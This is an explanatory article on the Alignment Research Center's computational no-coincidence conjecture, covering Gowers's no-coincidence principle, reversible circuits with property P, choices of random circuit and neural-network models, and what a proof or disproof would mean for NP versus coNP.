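# The computational no-coincidence conjecture

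## The idea of no coincidence and the exact conjecture

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unproved statement in complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work computational problems take. It concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on 0s and 1s. Put loosely, if a circuit of a certain kind has a property that would be extremely improbable in a circuit wired at random, then there is a short hint to structure that makes the property plausible, while for almost all random circuits no such hint exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on the safety of AI systems, formulated the conjecture in 2023. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks, but the idea behind the conjecture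 comes from pure mathematics.

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are nearly certain of some unproved statements and much less sure of others. One of his examples is the claim that pi is normal, which means that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for longer strings. Mathematicians widely believe this claim but are very far from a proof. They cannot even rule out that pi's digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

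Gowers defends the belief that pi is normal in two steps. First, if pi were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Second, nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows up within the first million digits, but computers had reached 62.8 trillion digits by the time he wrote, with no sign of one. The first step is an instance of what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. An outrageous coincidence is, roughly, something that is easy to describe and that we had every reason to think extremely unlikely. For example, the six digits of pi that start at the twentieth decimal place are 626433. Six zeros there would have been no less likely in advance, but more startling, because "six zeros" is such a simple description.

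On this view, "pi is almost certainly normal" means that there is probably no reason for pi not to be normal. Gowers bases the principle on mathematical experience rather than deriving it from a deeper one, and admits that he finds its success rather mysterious.

The no-coincidence principle differs from ordinary induction, though the two are easy to confuse. If the first million digits of pi contained a surplus of 3s, then by induction we would expect the surplus to continue. Under the principle, the surplus would have a reason, which may or may not predict more of it. As Jacob Hilton of ARC pointed out in the discussion of Neyman's post, if the surplus continued for no reason, induction would have succeeded but the principle would be false.

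A "reason" here can fall short of a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the limit the two kinds are equally common, but primes with remainder 3 are usually ahead. Below 100 there are thirteen of them against eleven, and primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861. Number theorists have a good idea why. In the formulas that describe how primes are distributed, the quantity that balances between the two remainders is the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the squares add only to that side, which therefore tends to have slightly fewer primes.

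That is a heuristic argument, one that makes a statement plausible but could be overturned by further considerations. When Neyman wrote, the only proof of the bias assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. These go beyond Riemann's original hypothesis, which concerns a single function, so proving that hypothesis alone would not complete the proof.

### Circuits, certificates and polynomial time

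A principle about "reasons" and "outrageous coincidences" is hard to prove or refute, so ARC looked for a setting where both terms could have exact counterparts, and chose circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits along wires through gates, each of which performs a small operation. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. It destroys information, because three different pairs of inputs give a 0.

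*Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) defines a reversible gate as one whose output is a one-to-one function of its input. Each such gate has an inverse, and running the inverse gates in the opposite order undoes a whole circuit. The NOT gate, which flips a bit, is reversible. So is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits and flips the third exactly when the first two are both 1; applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible circuit therefore permutes the possible bit strings, so no two inputs give the same output. With some extra bits set to 0 at the start, a reversible circuit can carry out any computation that an ordinary circuit can, and the number of gates grows only in proportion to the size of the ordinary circuit.

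Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers is efficient in this sense because it takes about n^2 steps, but trying all 2^n strings of n bits is not.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Gowers gives the example of whether a large number has a factor below some limit. Such a factor is a certificate, and it can be checked by division. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Some problems belong to both classes, but for the hardest problems in either class nobody knows short certificates for the opposite answer, and most complexity theorists believe that none exist in general.

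### The statement

Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. Deciding whether C has P is a coNP problem, since a single counterexample shows that C lacks P and can be checked by running the circuit. A proof that C has P must account for all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C together with an advice string and then accepts or rejects, such that:

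- for every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string exists.

An algorithm can trivially satisfy the first clause alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. Satisfying both is demanding because the same V has to work for circuits of every size and must not miss any circuit that has P. The advice string can be different for each circuit, and the conjecture does not guarantee that anyone could find it efficiently. ARC expects that the advice need not be much longer than the description of the circuit.

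For example, a circuit that flips every bit, with one NOT gate on each of its 3n wires, has P because any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. The advice string only needs to record that each of the last n wires passes through one NOT gate and no other gate.

In that case the advice amounts to a proof, but in general it does not have to. V may accept circuits that lack P, as long as it accepts no more than 1% of random circuits, and sometimes it must. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits then make no difference to P, which leaves 2^n relevant inputs, each with a 2^(-n) chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 1/e, so about 37% of such circuits should have P, and V must accept all of those. If nothing else distinguishes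 them, V has to accept them because a third of the wires are untouched, and it then accepts the other 63% too. Because V may accept some circuits that lack P, the conjecture is much weaker than the claim that NP equals coNP.

The formal statement is also weaker than what ARC believes. A verifier could satisfy both clauses using advice strings that can't naturally be read as describing structure. ARC acknowledges this and presents the conjecture as an imperfect attempt to formalize the informal claim.

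### How unlikely property P is

For P to play the part of an outrageous coincidence, a circuit must be very unlikely to have it by luck. To estimate the chance, replace the random circuit by a random permutation, a completely random shuffling of all 2^(3n) strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Each lands on an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2^(-n), so one expects about 2^n hits. Treating the inputs as independent, which is nearly right, the probability of no hits at all is

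(1 − 2^(-n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n).

For n = 10 this is e^(-1,024), or about 10^(-445). An exact count over permutations lowers this by a further factor of about e, which is negligible at this scale.

A tiny probability for one circuit does not rule out a coincidence in some circuit, because there are a great many circuits. ARC proposes a random circuit with n^2 layers, each containing n gates with three inputs and three outputs. Each of the 3n wires enters exactly one gate in each layer, with the wires assigned to gates at random. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

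For n = 10 that makes 1,000 gates, and 40,320^1,000 is about 10^4,606. In each of the 100 layers, the 30 wires can go to the 30 gate inputs in 30! ways, or about 10^32.4, which gives a further factor of about 10^3,242. The product is about 10^7,800. This is an upper limit, since many descriptions differ only in the order in which they list the gates of a layer or the inputs of a gate. Removing those duplicates leaves about 10^6,400.

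| n | Chance of P for a random permutation | Circuits, at most | Expected number with P by luck, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^(-445) | 10^7,800 | 10^7,400 |
| 16 | 10^(-28,500) | 10^34,500 | 10^6,000 |
| 17 | 10^(-56,900) | 10^41,800 | 10^(-15,200) |
| 20 | 10^(-455,000) | 10^69,600 | 10^(-386,000) |

On this model, we should therefore expect an enormous number of circuits to have P by chance at n = 10, but none from n = 17 on. This is because the number of digits in the circuit count grows only a little faster than n^3, while the number of zeros in the probability doubles each time n increases by one.

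Circuits that satisfy P by chance at small n don't undermine the conjecture. At n = 10 there are only 2^20 inputs to test, about a million, so V can try them all. Huge circuits on few bits aren't a problem either. They would need something like 2^n gates for some of them to satisfy P by chance, and V's allowed running time grows with the size of the circuit, so V could again check every input.

The permutation model is an idealisation, and for events this rare it is certainly wrong. The circuit that flips every bit is one of the 10^69,600 possible circuits at n = 20, so a random draw produces P with a probability of at least 10^(-69,600), far more than the 10^(-455,000) in the table. Neyman's guess is that the true share of circuits with P is exponentially small in n, whereas the model implies that it is doubly exponentially small. There are reasons to think that deep random reversible circuits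 resemble random permutations in ordinary respects, but no circuit short enough to write down computes a typical permutation. ARC infers that if the model predicts no circuits with P and some exist anyway, those circuits must depart from the model in some particular way, which it should be possible to describe in the advice string.

### Late patterns, long proofs and brute facts

Commenters on Neyman's post criticized the informal principle and doubted the formal version as well. One called the general principle almost certainly false, because some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they break and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The commenter argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if the two never occurred together.

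The commenter's example of a late break was Skewes's number. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes lie below x, and the estimate is too high for every x checked directly. Yet it is a theorem that the estimate is sometimes too low. Stanley Skewes gave an immense upper bound for the first such x, and later work suggests a value near 10^316. This is excellent evidence against naive induction but very weak evidence against the no-coincidence principle, because the long run of overestimates has a reason, the same one as in Chebyshev's bias: the formula in effect counts squares of primes at half weight along with the primes. The same theory explains why the estimate must eventually be too low for some x.

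Gowers gives a similar example. The number e^(pi√163) agrees with a whole number to twelve decimal places, but no further, because it has a natural series expansion in which the first two terms are whole numbers and the rest are tiny. He adds that if pi were not normal, the opposite would have to happen, with a pattern beginning only after trillions of digits, and that it is very hard to imagine what a proof of this could look like.

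Long proofs are a more serious objection. By Gödel's speed-up theorem, any reasonably strong formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of deduction) has some statements that it can prove only with extremely long proofs, although a stronger system proves them quickly. These statements would be a problem for the principle if "reason" meant "short proof in a given system". Hilton replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the conjecture has no proof system built into it, since V only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. The commenter disagreed, arguing that any system of heuristics will also have some definite strength and therefore Gödel statements of its own.

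That answer shows less than it seems to, because V does not have to prove anything. A Gödel statement for V's rules would be a truth that V cannot prove. Someone could build a circuit that has P exactly when no short string is a proof of a contradiction from certain axioms. But the circuit's design would be conspicuously different from that of a random circuit, and V could accept it for that reason alone. Refuting the conjecture requires circuits that have P but that V, whatever advice it gets, cannot accept without also accepting too many random circuits. The speed-up theorem neither provides such circuits nor rules them out.

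The same commenter preferred Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what many simple systems will do is to run them. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule, may run for 15,000 steps without stopping, and there may be no further explanation for this. On this view, most true mathematical statements are brute facts, and the principle looks sound only because mathematicians choose to study the attractive exceptions.

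Hilton replied that a coincidence calls for a reason only when it is too improbable for the number of statements among which one might have found it. If n bits are enough to pick out the statement, its probability of being true by chance must be far below 2^(-n). For example, ten bits can single out one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there is no need to look for reasons. Hilton was not sure that Gowers meant quite this by "outrageous", but the rule fits one of Gowers's judgments. Pi has a run of six 9s within its first thousand decimal places. The odds against that are about a thousand to one, and Gowers finds it surprising but not surprising enough to demand an explanation. The run could have been of any of the ten digits, and it could have appeared in many other famous constants.

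Hilton's rule works well against Wolfram's ordinary examples. Automata that run for some particular number of steps are common, so we should expect brute facts about them, and the principle never applied to them. It does apply to property P, since for large n chance should not produce P in any circuit. But Hilton's rule only identifies where the principle applies. The conjecture adds that no circuit has P without a reason shorter than a check of every input. Counting cannot settle whether this is true, because it treats each circuit as an independent random draw from the permutations, and circuits with P are exactly the ones for which that treatment fails. These circuits might differ from random permutations in ways too intricate for any short advice string to capture.

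There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC generated some small reversible circuits with property P, and that in each case the structure responsible was obvious. But small circuits leave little room for P to hold by an intricate accident, and Neyman says that for large circuits ARC's belief rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle. He adds that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

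## Which random circuits the conjecture can use

The conjecture compares circuits that have property P with random circuits, so what it claims depends on how the random circuits are chosen. It must be surprising for a random circuit to have P, and a verifier must not be able to rule P out by running the circuit on a few inputs. The Alignment Research Center settled on reversible circuits after trying simpler settings, which either failed one of these requirements or were too simple to be instructive.

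### Triangles in random graphs

ARC's earliest setting used random graphs instead of circuits. Each graph has three groups of n points, and any two points from different groups are joined with probability about 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, such a graph has n^1.5 edges and n^1.5 triangles, and the number of triangles has a standard deviation of n^0.75. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε above zero, which is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, the chance of such an excess would be roughly e^(-n^(2+2ε)). There are only 2^(3n^2) such graphs, so for large n we should expect none of them to reach the threshold by chance.

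A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles. ARC therefore allowed V only time linear in the length of the edge list, which is too little for the obvious ways of counting. With this limit, the no-coincidence statement for triangles is a theorem. For large n, every graph above the threshold has an advice string that V accepts, and the chance that a random graph has one tends to zero.

One way to prove it is to write the edges between two of the groups as an n-by-n matrix of 0s and 1s and subtract the edge probability from every entry. For a random graph, the resulting matrix almost never stretches any vector by more than a constant times n^0.25. A graph above the threshold either has points with abnormal numbers of edges, which V can check directly, or has a matrix that stretches some vector by about n^(0.25+ε). The advice string gives that vector, and V can check it with a single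 multiplication. In this proof, every large surplus of triangles comes from one kind of irregularity. Hilton called the reason for the theorem relatively uninteresting because the setting was not rich enough.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides, in graphs whose groups form a ring, and to permanents. The permanent of a square table is a sum of products, one for each way of picking one entry from every row with no two in the same column. Computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. But ARC found permanents no more interesting than triangles for this purpose, and moved on to circuits.

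### Circuits that lose information

ARC's first circuit version of the conjecture used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the outrageous property was that the output is always 1. If random circuits behaved like random functions, V would need no advice. It could run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if every output was 1. It would accept every circuit with the property but only 1 in 128 random circuits, which is within the 1% that the conjecture allows.

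Random circuits do not behave like random functions. Gates such as AND destroy information, so two different strings can enter a layer of gates and come out the same, and no later layer can then separate them. In some of the most natural kinds of deep random circuit, nearly all inputs merge, so most circuits give the same output for every input, and a circuit that always outputs 1 is not unusual.

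ARC next considered circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output n zeros. A random function would give that output on about 2^n of its 2^(2n) inputs, so sampling no longer works because V would need about 2^n tries to find one. But deep random circuits of this shape are still mostly constant, and a constant circuit never outputs n zeros unless that is its only output.

Reversible gates solve this because each layer maps different strings to different strings. Property P keeps the proportions of the previous version, since fixing the last n input bits at zero leaves 2n bits free to vary, and only n output bits matter.

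### Nearly independent outputs

Different outputs could still be closely related to one another. ARC needs a random circuit's outputs to look like independent random strings, and research on this question goes back to Gowers himself. Gowers (1996), in *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube*, described a simple way to permute bit strings at random that uses few random choices but still sends any m distinct strings to m distinct strings that are distributed almost uniformly.

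Later authors write k for m and call this approximate k-wise independence. A random permutation has this property with error ε if, for any k distinct inputs, the probability of any event involving their k outputs is within ε of its value for a completely random permutation. *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* (Brodsky and Hoory, 2008) studies gates that flip one bit according to some function of two others. For fixed k and ε, its bound on the number of gates needed grows roughly as the square of the number of wires, while Gowers's grows roughly as the eighth power.

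Gay, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that circuits with a much more regular layout also work. In one of their designs, the wires lie in a row and each gate acts on three neighbouring wires. With N wires and a depth of N·k^2 layers, up to logarithmic factors, the circuit is k-wise independent with error 2^(-Nk). In their main result, the wires form a square grid, and the depth falls to about √N·k^3, but the error rises to 2^(-√N·k). The depth's dependence on N is the best possible for each layout, since with fewer layers some wires could not influence each other.

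These theorems do not cover ARC's random circuits, whose gates act on randomly chosen triples of wires. But those circuits have n^2 layers on 3n wires, far more than should be needed to make pairs nearly independent.

Pairs are enough to prove that P is rare. Let X be the number of inputs ending in n zeros whose outputs also end in n zeros, so that P holds exactly when X = 0. The mean of X is about 2^n. If the outputs are independent in pairs, the variance of X is the sum of the variances of 2^(2n) separate events, which comes to at most 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that X lies at least a distance d from its mean is at most the variance divided by d^2. For X to be zero, d must be 2^n, so

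Pr(P) ≤ 2^n / (2^n)^2 = 2^(-n).

The outputs of a real circuit are not exactly independent. They must all differ, which only lowers the variance. The approximation error raises it, but in the row layout, with N = 3n and k = 2, the error is 2^(-6n) per pair. There are fewer than 2^(4n) pairs, so the total error is at most about 2^(-2n), which is negligible compared with a variance of 2^n. The grid's error is too large for this argument.

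For n = 20 the bound is about one in a million, while the random-permutation model gives 10^(-455,000). Independence among more outputs narrows the gap, since the same method with higher moments gives a constant times 2^(-nk/2) for a fixed even k. But the doubly exponential figure remains a heuristic. The weak bound is still useful because Hilton said that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare among random circuits. For the row layout, Chebyshev's inequality shows that P is rare without any unproved assumption.

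ARC models circuits as random permutations because of a stronger conjecture, also due to Gowers, that deep random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm that can query the circuit on inputs of its choice can distinguish it from a random permutation. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes the stronger conjecture as still wide open. A proof would also show that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm.

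Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that a composition of simple local steps is pseudorandom if it is nearly 4-wise independent. Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) disproved this in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, with a counterexample that works for k-wise independence with any constant k. They designed its local step for the purpose, so it doesn't refute Gowers's conjecture about ordinary random gates, but near-independence alone is no longer a good argument for that conjecture.

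Pseudorandomness would not by itself show that P is rare, either. An algorithm limited to queries would typically need about 2^n tries to find an input that violates P, so a family of permutations could pass every polynomial-time test and still have P. Proving that P is rare requires a statistical argument such as the one above.

### The choice of gates

A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that the conjecture would be trivial if the random circuits were made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips a bit only if two other bits are 1, so such a circuit maps all zeros to all zeros. This input and output both end in n zeros, so the circuit lacks P. Without using any advice, V could run any circuit on the all-zeros input and reject if the output ended in n zeros. It would accept every circuit with P and reject every random one.

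The commenter wondered how Gay and colleagues avoid the problem. Each of their gates flips one bit when a function of two other bits equals 1. That function can be any of the sixteen possible, including the one that always equals 1, which makes the gate a plain NOT. ARC draws its gates from all one-to-one functions on three bits, and seven in eight of these send 000 to a different output.

Gates on only two wires would fail for another reason. Every one-to-one function on two bits is affine, meaning that each output bit is the sum of some input bits, possibly plus 1, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Any circuit built from such gates is also affine. Whether it has P therefore depends on whether n linear equations in 2n unknowns have a solution, and V can check this by Gaussian elimination.

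A random affine permutation is exactly pairwise independent but has P with probability about 2^(-n-1). Chebyshev's bound is therefore within a factor of about two of the best bound provable from pairwise independence alone.

Even with three-bit gates, a circuit with more than three wires can produce at most half of all permutations. Each gate makes the same swaps of strings for every setting of the wires it does not touch, so the total number of swaps is even, and permutations that need an odd number are out of reach. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) notes that this restriction does not matter for its results. Detecting it would require knowing almost every output.

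### What small circuits with P look like

A commenter asked why, if a circuit is drawn uniformly at random from all reversible circuits of a certain depth that have P, that circuit should have a short explanation. The small circuits with P whose structure ARC found obvious came up in the reply.

A calculation with ARC's random gates suggests why typical cases look so simple. P holds if one of the last n input bits, which are all 0, passes through the whole circuit without mixing with any other bit and comes out flipped to 1 among the last n output bits. A random three-bit gate passes on a given bit unmixed, flipped or not, with probability 3/35. The chance that one particular wire makes P hold in this way is therefore (3/35)^(n^2)/6. For n = 20 this is more than 10^(-428), which is tiny but far larger than the probability of P under the random-permutation model.

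If circuits have P for simple reasons much more often than for intricate ones, then a random sample of circuits with P will consist almost entirely of simple cases. This could be true at every circuit size, so larger experiments of the same kind might add little. The conjecture covers every circuit with P, including the rare intricate ones that such a sample would miss.

### Random neural networks

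In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed replacing reversible circuits with untrained neural networks, whose weights are random. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each sum. Their version of property P is that no input from a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative.

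As with circuits, the outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that this depends on the activation function σ. They scale the weights so that the sums for any one input keep a variance of 1 from layer to layer, and then follow the correlation k between the sums for two different inputs. In a very wide network, the next layer's correlation is

g(k) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)^2],

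where u and v are standard normal variables with correlation k, and E denotes an average. Applying g over and over gives the correlation at any depth.

If two inputs are uncorrelated, their correlation after one layer is g(0), which is the squared mean of σ(u) divided by the mean of σ(u)². A layer therefore makes uncorrelated inputs correlated unless σ(u) has mean zero. If the mean is zero and σ is nonlinear, every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 shrinks towards zero with depth, eventually at an exponential rate. For nonlinear σ, the outputs therefore become nearly independent exactly when the mean is zero.

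The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition. Its mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.4, and g(0) is 1/π, so two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one application of g. The correlation rises to 0.49 after two applications and 0.60 after three, and approaches 1 with further applications. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats all inputs almost alike, much as ARC's early circuits did.

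Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its mean zero. The slope of g near zero is then (1/4)/(1/2 − 1/(2π)), or about 0.73, so each layer multiplies a small correlation by about 0.73. Ten layers reduce it to about a twentieth of its original size. The S-shaped function tanh has zero mean without a shift, and Dunbar and Aaronson use it in their conjecture.

These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and at width n they need a correction of order 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson's argument also relies on an approximation that ignores even smaller terms. The networks may have to be exponentially wide to make the dependence between outputs exponentially small, which reversible circuits achieve at polynomial size. If the dependence is only polynomially small, the Chebyshev argument fails because the errors from exponentially many pairs of inputs add up.

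Their formal conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. The inputs are all strings of n entries, each 1 or −1, and the rest follows ARC's statement, with a polynomial-time V and a 99% clause. But the property is not rare with these numbers. Each of the 2^n inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(-n), so the expected number of such inputs is one. If these events are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input. V would have to accept all of those networks, which contradicts the 99% clause. If only the first half of the outputs had to be negative, the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2), and having no such input would again be an outrageous coincidence.

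Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They offer it as the right neural-network analogue of ARC's conjecture. Neural networks are closer than reversible circuits to the systems ARC wants to explain.

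## What its truth or falsity would mean for complexity theory

Property P is rare among random circuits, but deciding whether a given circuit has it is as hard as any problem in coNP. The conjecture is therefore related to whether NP equals coNP.

### Deciding P is coNP-hard

The proof translates a known hard problem into questions about the property P. An ordinary circuit D with many input bits and one output bit is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, so unsatisfiability is among the hardest in coNP.

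ARC turns D into a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, in three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. C never changes x or y. It also leaves z alone if D(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Now let z start as n zeros. If D(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (ARC wrote "satisfiable" at this point, but its construction gives the opposite.)

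C also has to consist of small reversible gates, and evaluating D takes scratch space for the intermediate results. The last n bits can provide it, since they start at zero on all the inputs that matter for P. If n is larger than the number of gates in D, C can work like this:

1. Evaluate D gate by gate, writing each result onto a fresh zero among the last n bits.
2. Copy D's output onto one more zero.
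3. Run step 1 backwards, which returns the other scratch bits to zero.
4. Flip the copied bit.

The last n output bits are all zero exactly when D(x) = 1. C needs only about twice as many gates as D. On inputs that do not end in n zeros, this version may behave differently from ARC's, but P does not depend on those inputs.

Hardness is less obvious when the scratch bits are not guaranteed to start at zero. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, considered whether two reversible circuits agree on every input, whatever values the scratch bits start with. This problem is also among the hardest in coNP, but the proof relies on Barrington's theorem, which makes it possible to evaluate a formula while storing only a few bits.

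### Why 99% is weaker than 100%

Suppose V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, whatever the advice, instead of only 99% of random circuits. Any advice string that V accepts would then certify that the circuit has P. By the translation above, every problem in coNP would have short certificates for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such certificates for P exist. The 100% version is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe is false.

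This argument fails at 99%, because the translation produces circuits that look nothing like random ones. ARC's random circuits have n^3 gates. If we pad C to that size, only about 2n of its gates do anything, whereas in a random circuit only one gate in 40,320 does nothing. V can accept all such circuits by counting the gates that do something, without finding out whether D is satisfiable.

ARC gave a more general version of this reason when a commenter asked about NP and coNP. In a long random string of bits, the share of zeros is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but a few strings are exceptions. Likewise, 99% of random circuits look random, but some don't. V only has to detect a departure from randomness that could allow the circuit to have P, whereas a verifier for the 100% version would have to determine whether the circuit has P.

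Circuits that leave their first n bits alone and scramble the rest show how much harder the 100% version would be. About 1/e of them have P, and the 99% version allows V to accept them all. The 100% version would require V to accept some advice for each circuit with P and none for the others. The two groups differ only in whether any of 2^n scrambled strings happens to end in n zeros, so there seems to be nothing else for the advice to describe.

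Neyman calls 99% a somewhat lazy choice. He suspects that the conjecture would still hold if V had to reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. It might also hold if V had to reject a share of 1 − ε, for any ε > 0, provided the advice or the running time may grow as ε shrinks. As the required share approaches 100%, V can accept fewer circuits merely for looking unusual, so it has to check more closely whether the unusual feature bears on P.

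### What a proof or a disproof would imply

If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true as long as P is rare, because V can require a valid certificate that the circuit has P and so accept only circuits that have it. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ.

Disproving the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP directly. Here "P" is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and is unrelated to property P. If P were equal to NP, it would also be equal to coNP, since swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a polynomial-time algorithm gives another polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture would then be true.

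In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that one basic form of satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm falls far short of giving subexponential algorithms for all of NP and leaves NP versus coNP open.

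The main gain from proving the conjecture would be V itself, especially if the proof constructed V explicitly, but a proof would not settle whether NP equals coNP. ARC compares V to a program that checks formal proofs, except that V would check heuristic arguments written in their own formal language.

However, ARC doubts that a proof exists. It expects the conjecture, if true, to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which means that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to rule out that any circuit, of any size, has P by chance. This is extremely unlikely for large n, but that does not prove it never happens. If the conjecture is true, ZFC cannot refute it, assuming the axioms are sound.

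This expectation rests on the assumption that nobody can prove NP = coNP, because that proof and a proof that P is rare would together prove the conjecture. Despite the expected independence, ARC thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that very probably works. It also accepts that the formal statement may be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a clever verifier that relies on sampling, and considers this more likely than the statement being false for an unsatisfying reason.

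### Why explicit circuits cannot refute it

A single circuit with P that V misses does not refute the conjecture, because V can include a list of exceptions. A refutation needs infinitely many such circuits. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that nobody could ever prove that a particular family of circuits was a counterexample, because the proof that every member has P would be a single finite text, and V could accept that text, with small changes, as the advice for each member.

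The argument works even without a proof, for any fixed polynomial-time recipe that only produces circuits with P. If the recipe makes random choices, the advice string records them. V repeats the construction and accepts if the result is the circuit in question. This adds only circuits with P to those V accepts, and such circuits are rare.

Obfuscation, an important case, rewrites a circuit to hide how it works without changing the function it computes. Someone could start with the circuit that flips every bit and keep rewriting it until, perhaps, no efficient algorithm could distinguish the result from a random circuit. The result would have P for no visible reason. But the advice string can contain the original circuit and every step of the rewriting, which V can check. The conjecture only requires this advice to exist, even though obfuscation may well make it impossible to find.

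V can also accept circuits because they have short descriptions. At n = 20, it takes about 231,000 bits to specify one of ARC's random circuits. Fewer than one in 500 of them have a description at least ten bits shorter, because there are too few strings that short. So V can take a program as advice, run it for a fixed polynomial time, and accept if the program prints the circuit and is at least ten bits shorter than the usual description. This lets V accept circuits from explicit families even when nobody knows whether those circuits have P.

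Every large circuit with P has a shorter description in principle. If a random circuit has P with probability at most 2^(-n), we could list all the circuits with P and describe each one by its position in the list, which would save at least n bits. But recovering a circuit from its position means compiling the list, and we know of no efficient way to do that. The conjecture would follow if an efficient method could recover every circuit with P from a description that was ten bits shorter.

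Neyman replied to the commenter that the argument rules out only constructive disproofs. Someone might show that every V misses some circuit with property P, without giving an example. The missed circuits could not all come from one efficient procedure that guarantees P, so searching obfuscated circuits of known origin for counterexamples is unlikely to help.

### Amplifying the conjecture

The hardness of P also suggests a way to make V more accurate. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which glauberdebona posted on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2025, is an attempt to reduce the error rate of a verifier that is wrong about at most 1% of the random circuits without P.

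A circuit is a false alarm if it lacks P but V accepts it with some advice string. That advice string and an input that violates P together form a short certificate that the circuit is a false alarm, so recognising false alarms is an NP problem. Recognising circuits that lack P is NP-complete, so some efficient translation f turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm.

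The new verifier asks for two advice strings and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) has P too, and suitable advice exists for both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, and V may reject it. Suppose V rejects f(C) for at least a fraction δ of the false alarms. The share of false alarms then falls from 0.01 to at most 0.01(1 − δ). Repeating the step m times, with a new translation each time, brings it down to at most

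0.01(1 − δ)^m.

With δ = 0.1, it takes 88 rounds to get below one in a million.

Each round doubles the number of times the original V has to run, so 88 rounds need 2^88 runs, or about 3 × 10^26. The translations may also enlarge the circuit. If each one squares the circuit's size, 88 in a row raise the size to the power 2^88. The running time is still polynomial for any fixed ε, the permitted share of false alarms, but the exponent grows as a power of 1/ε.

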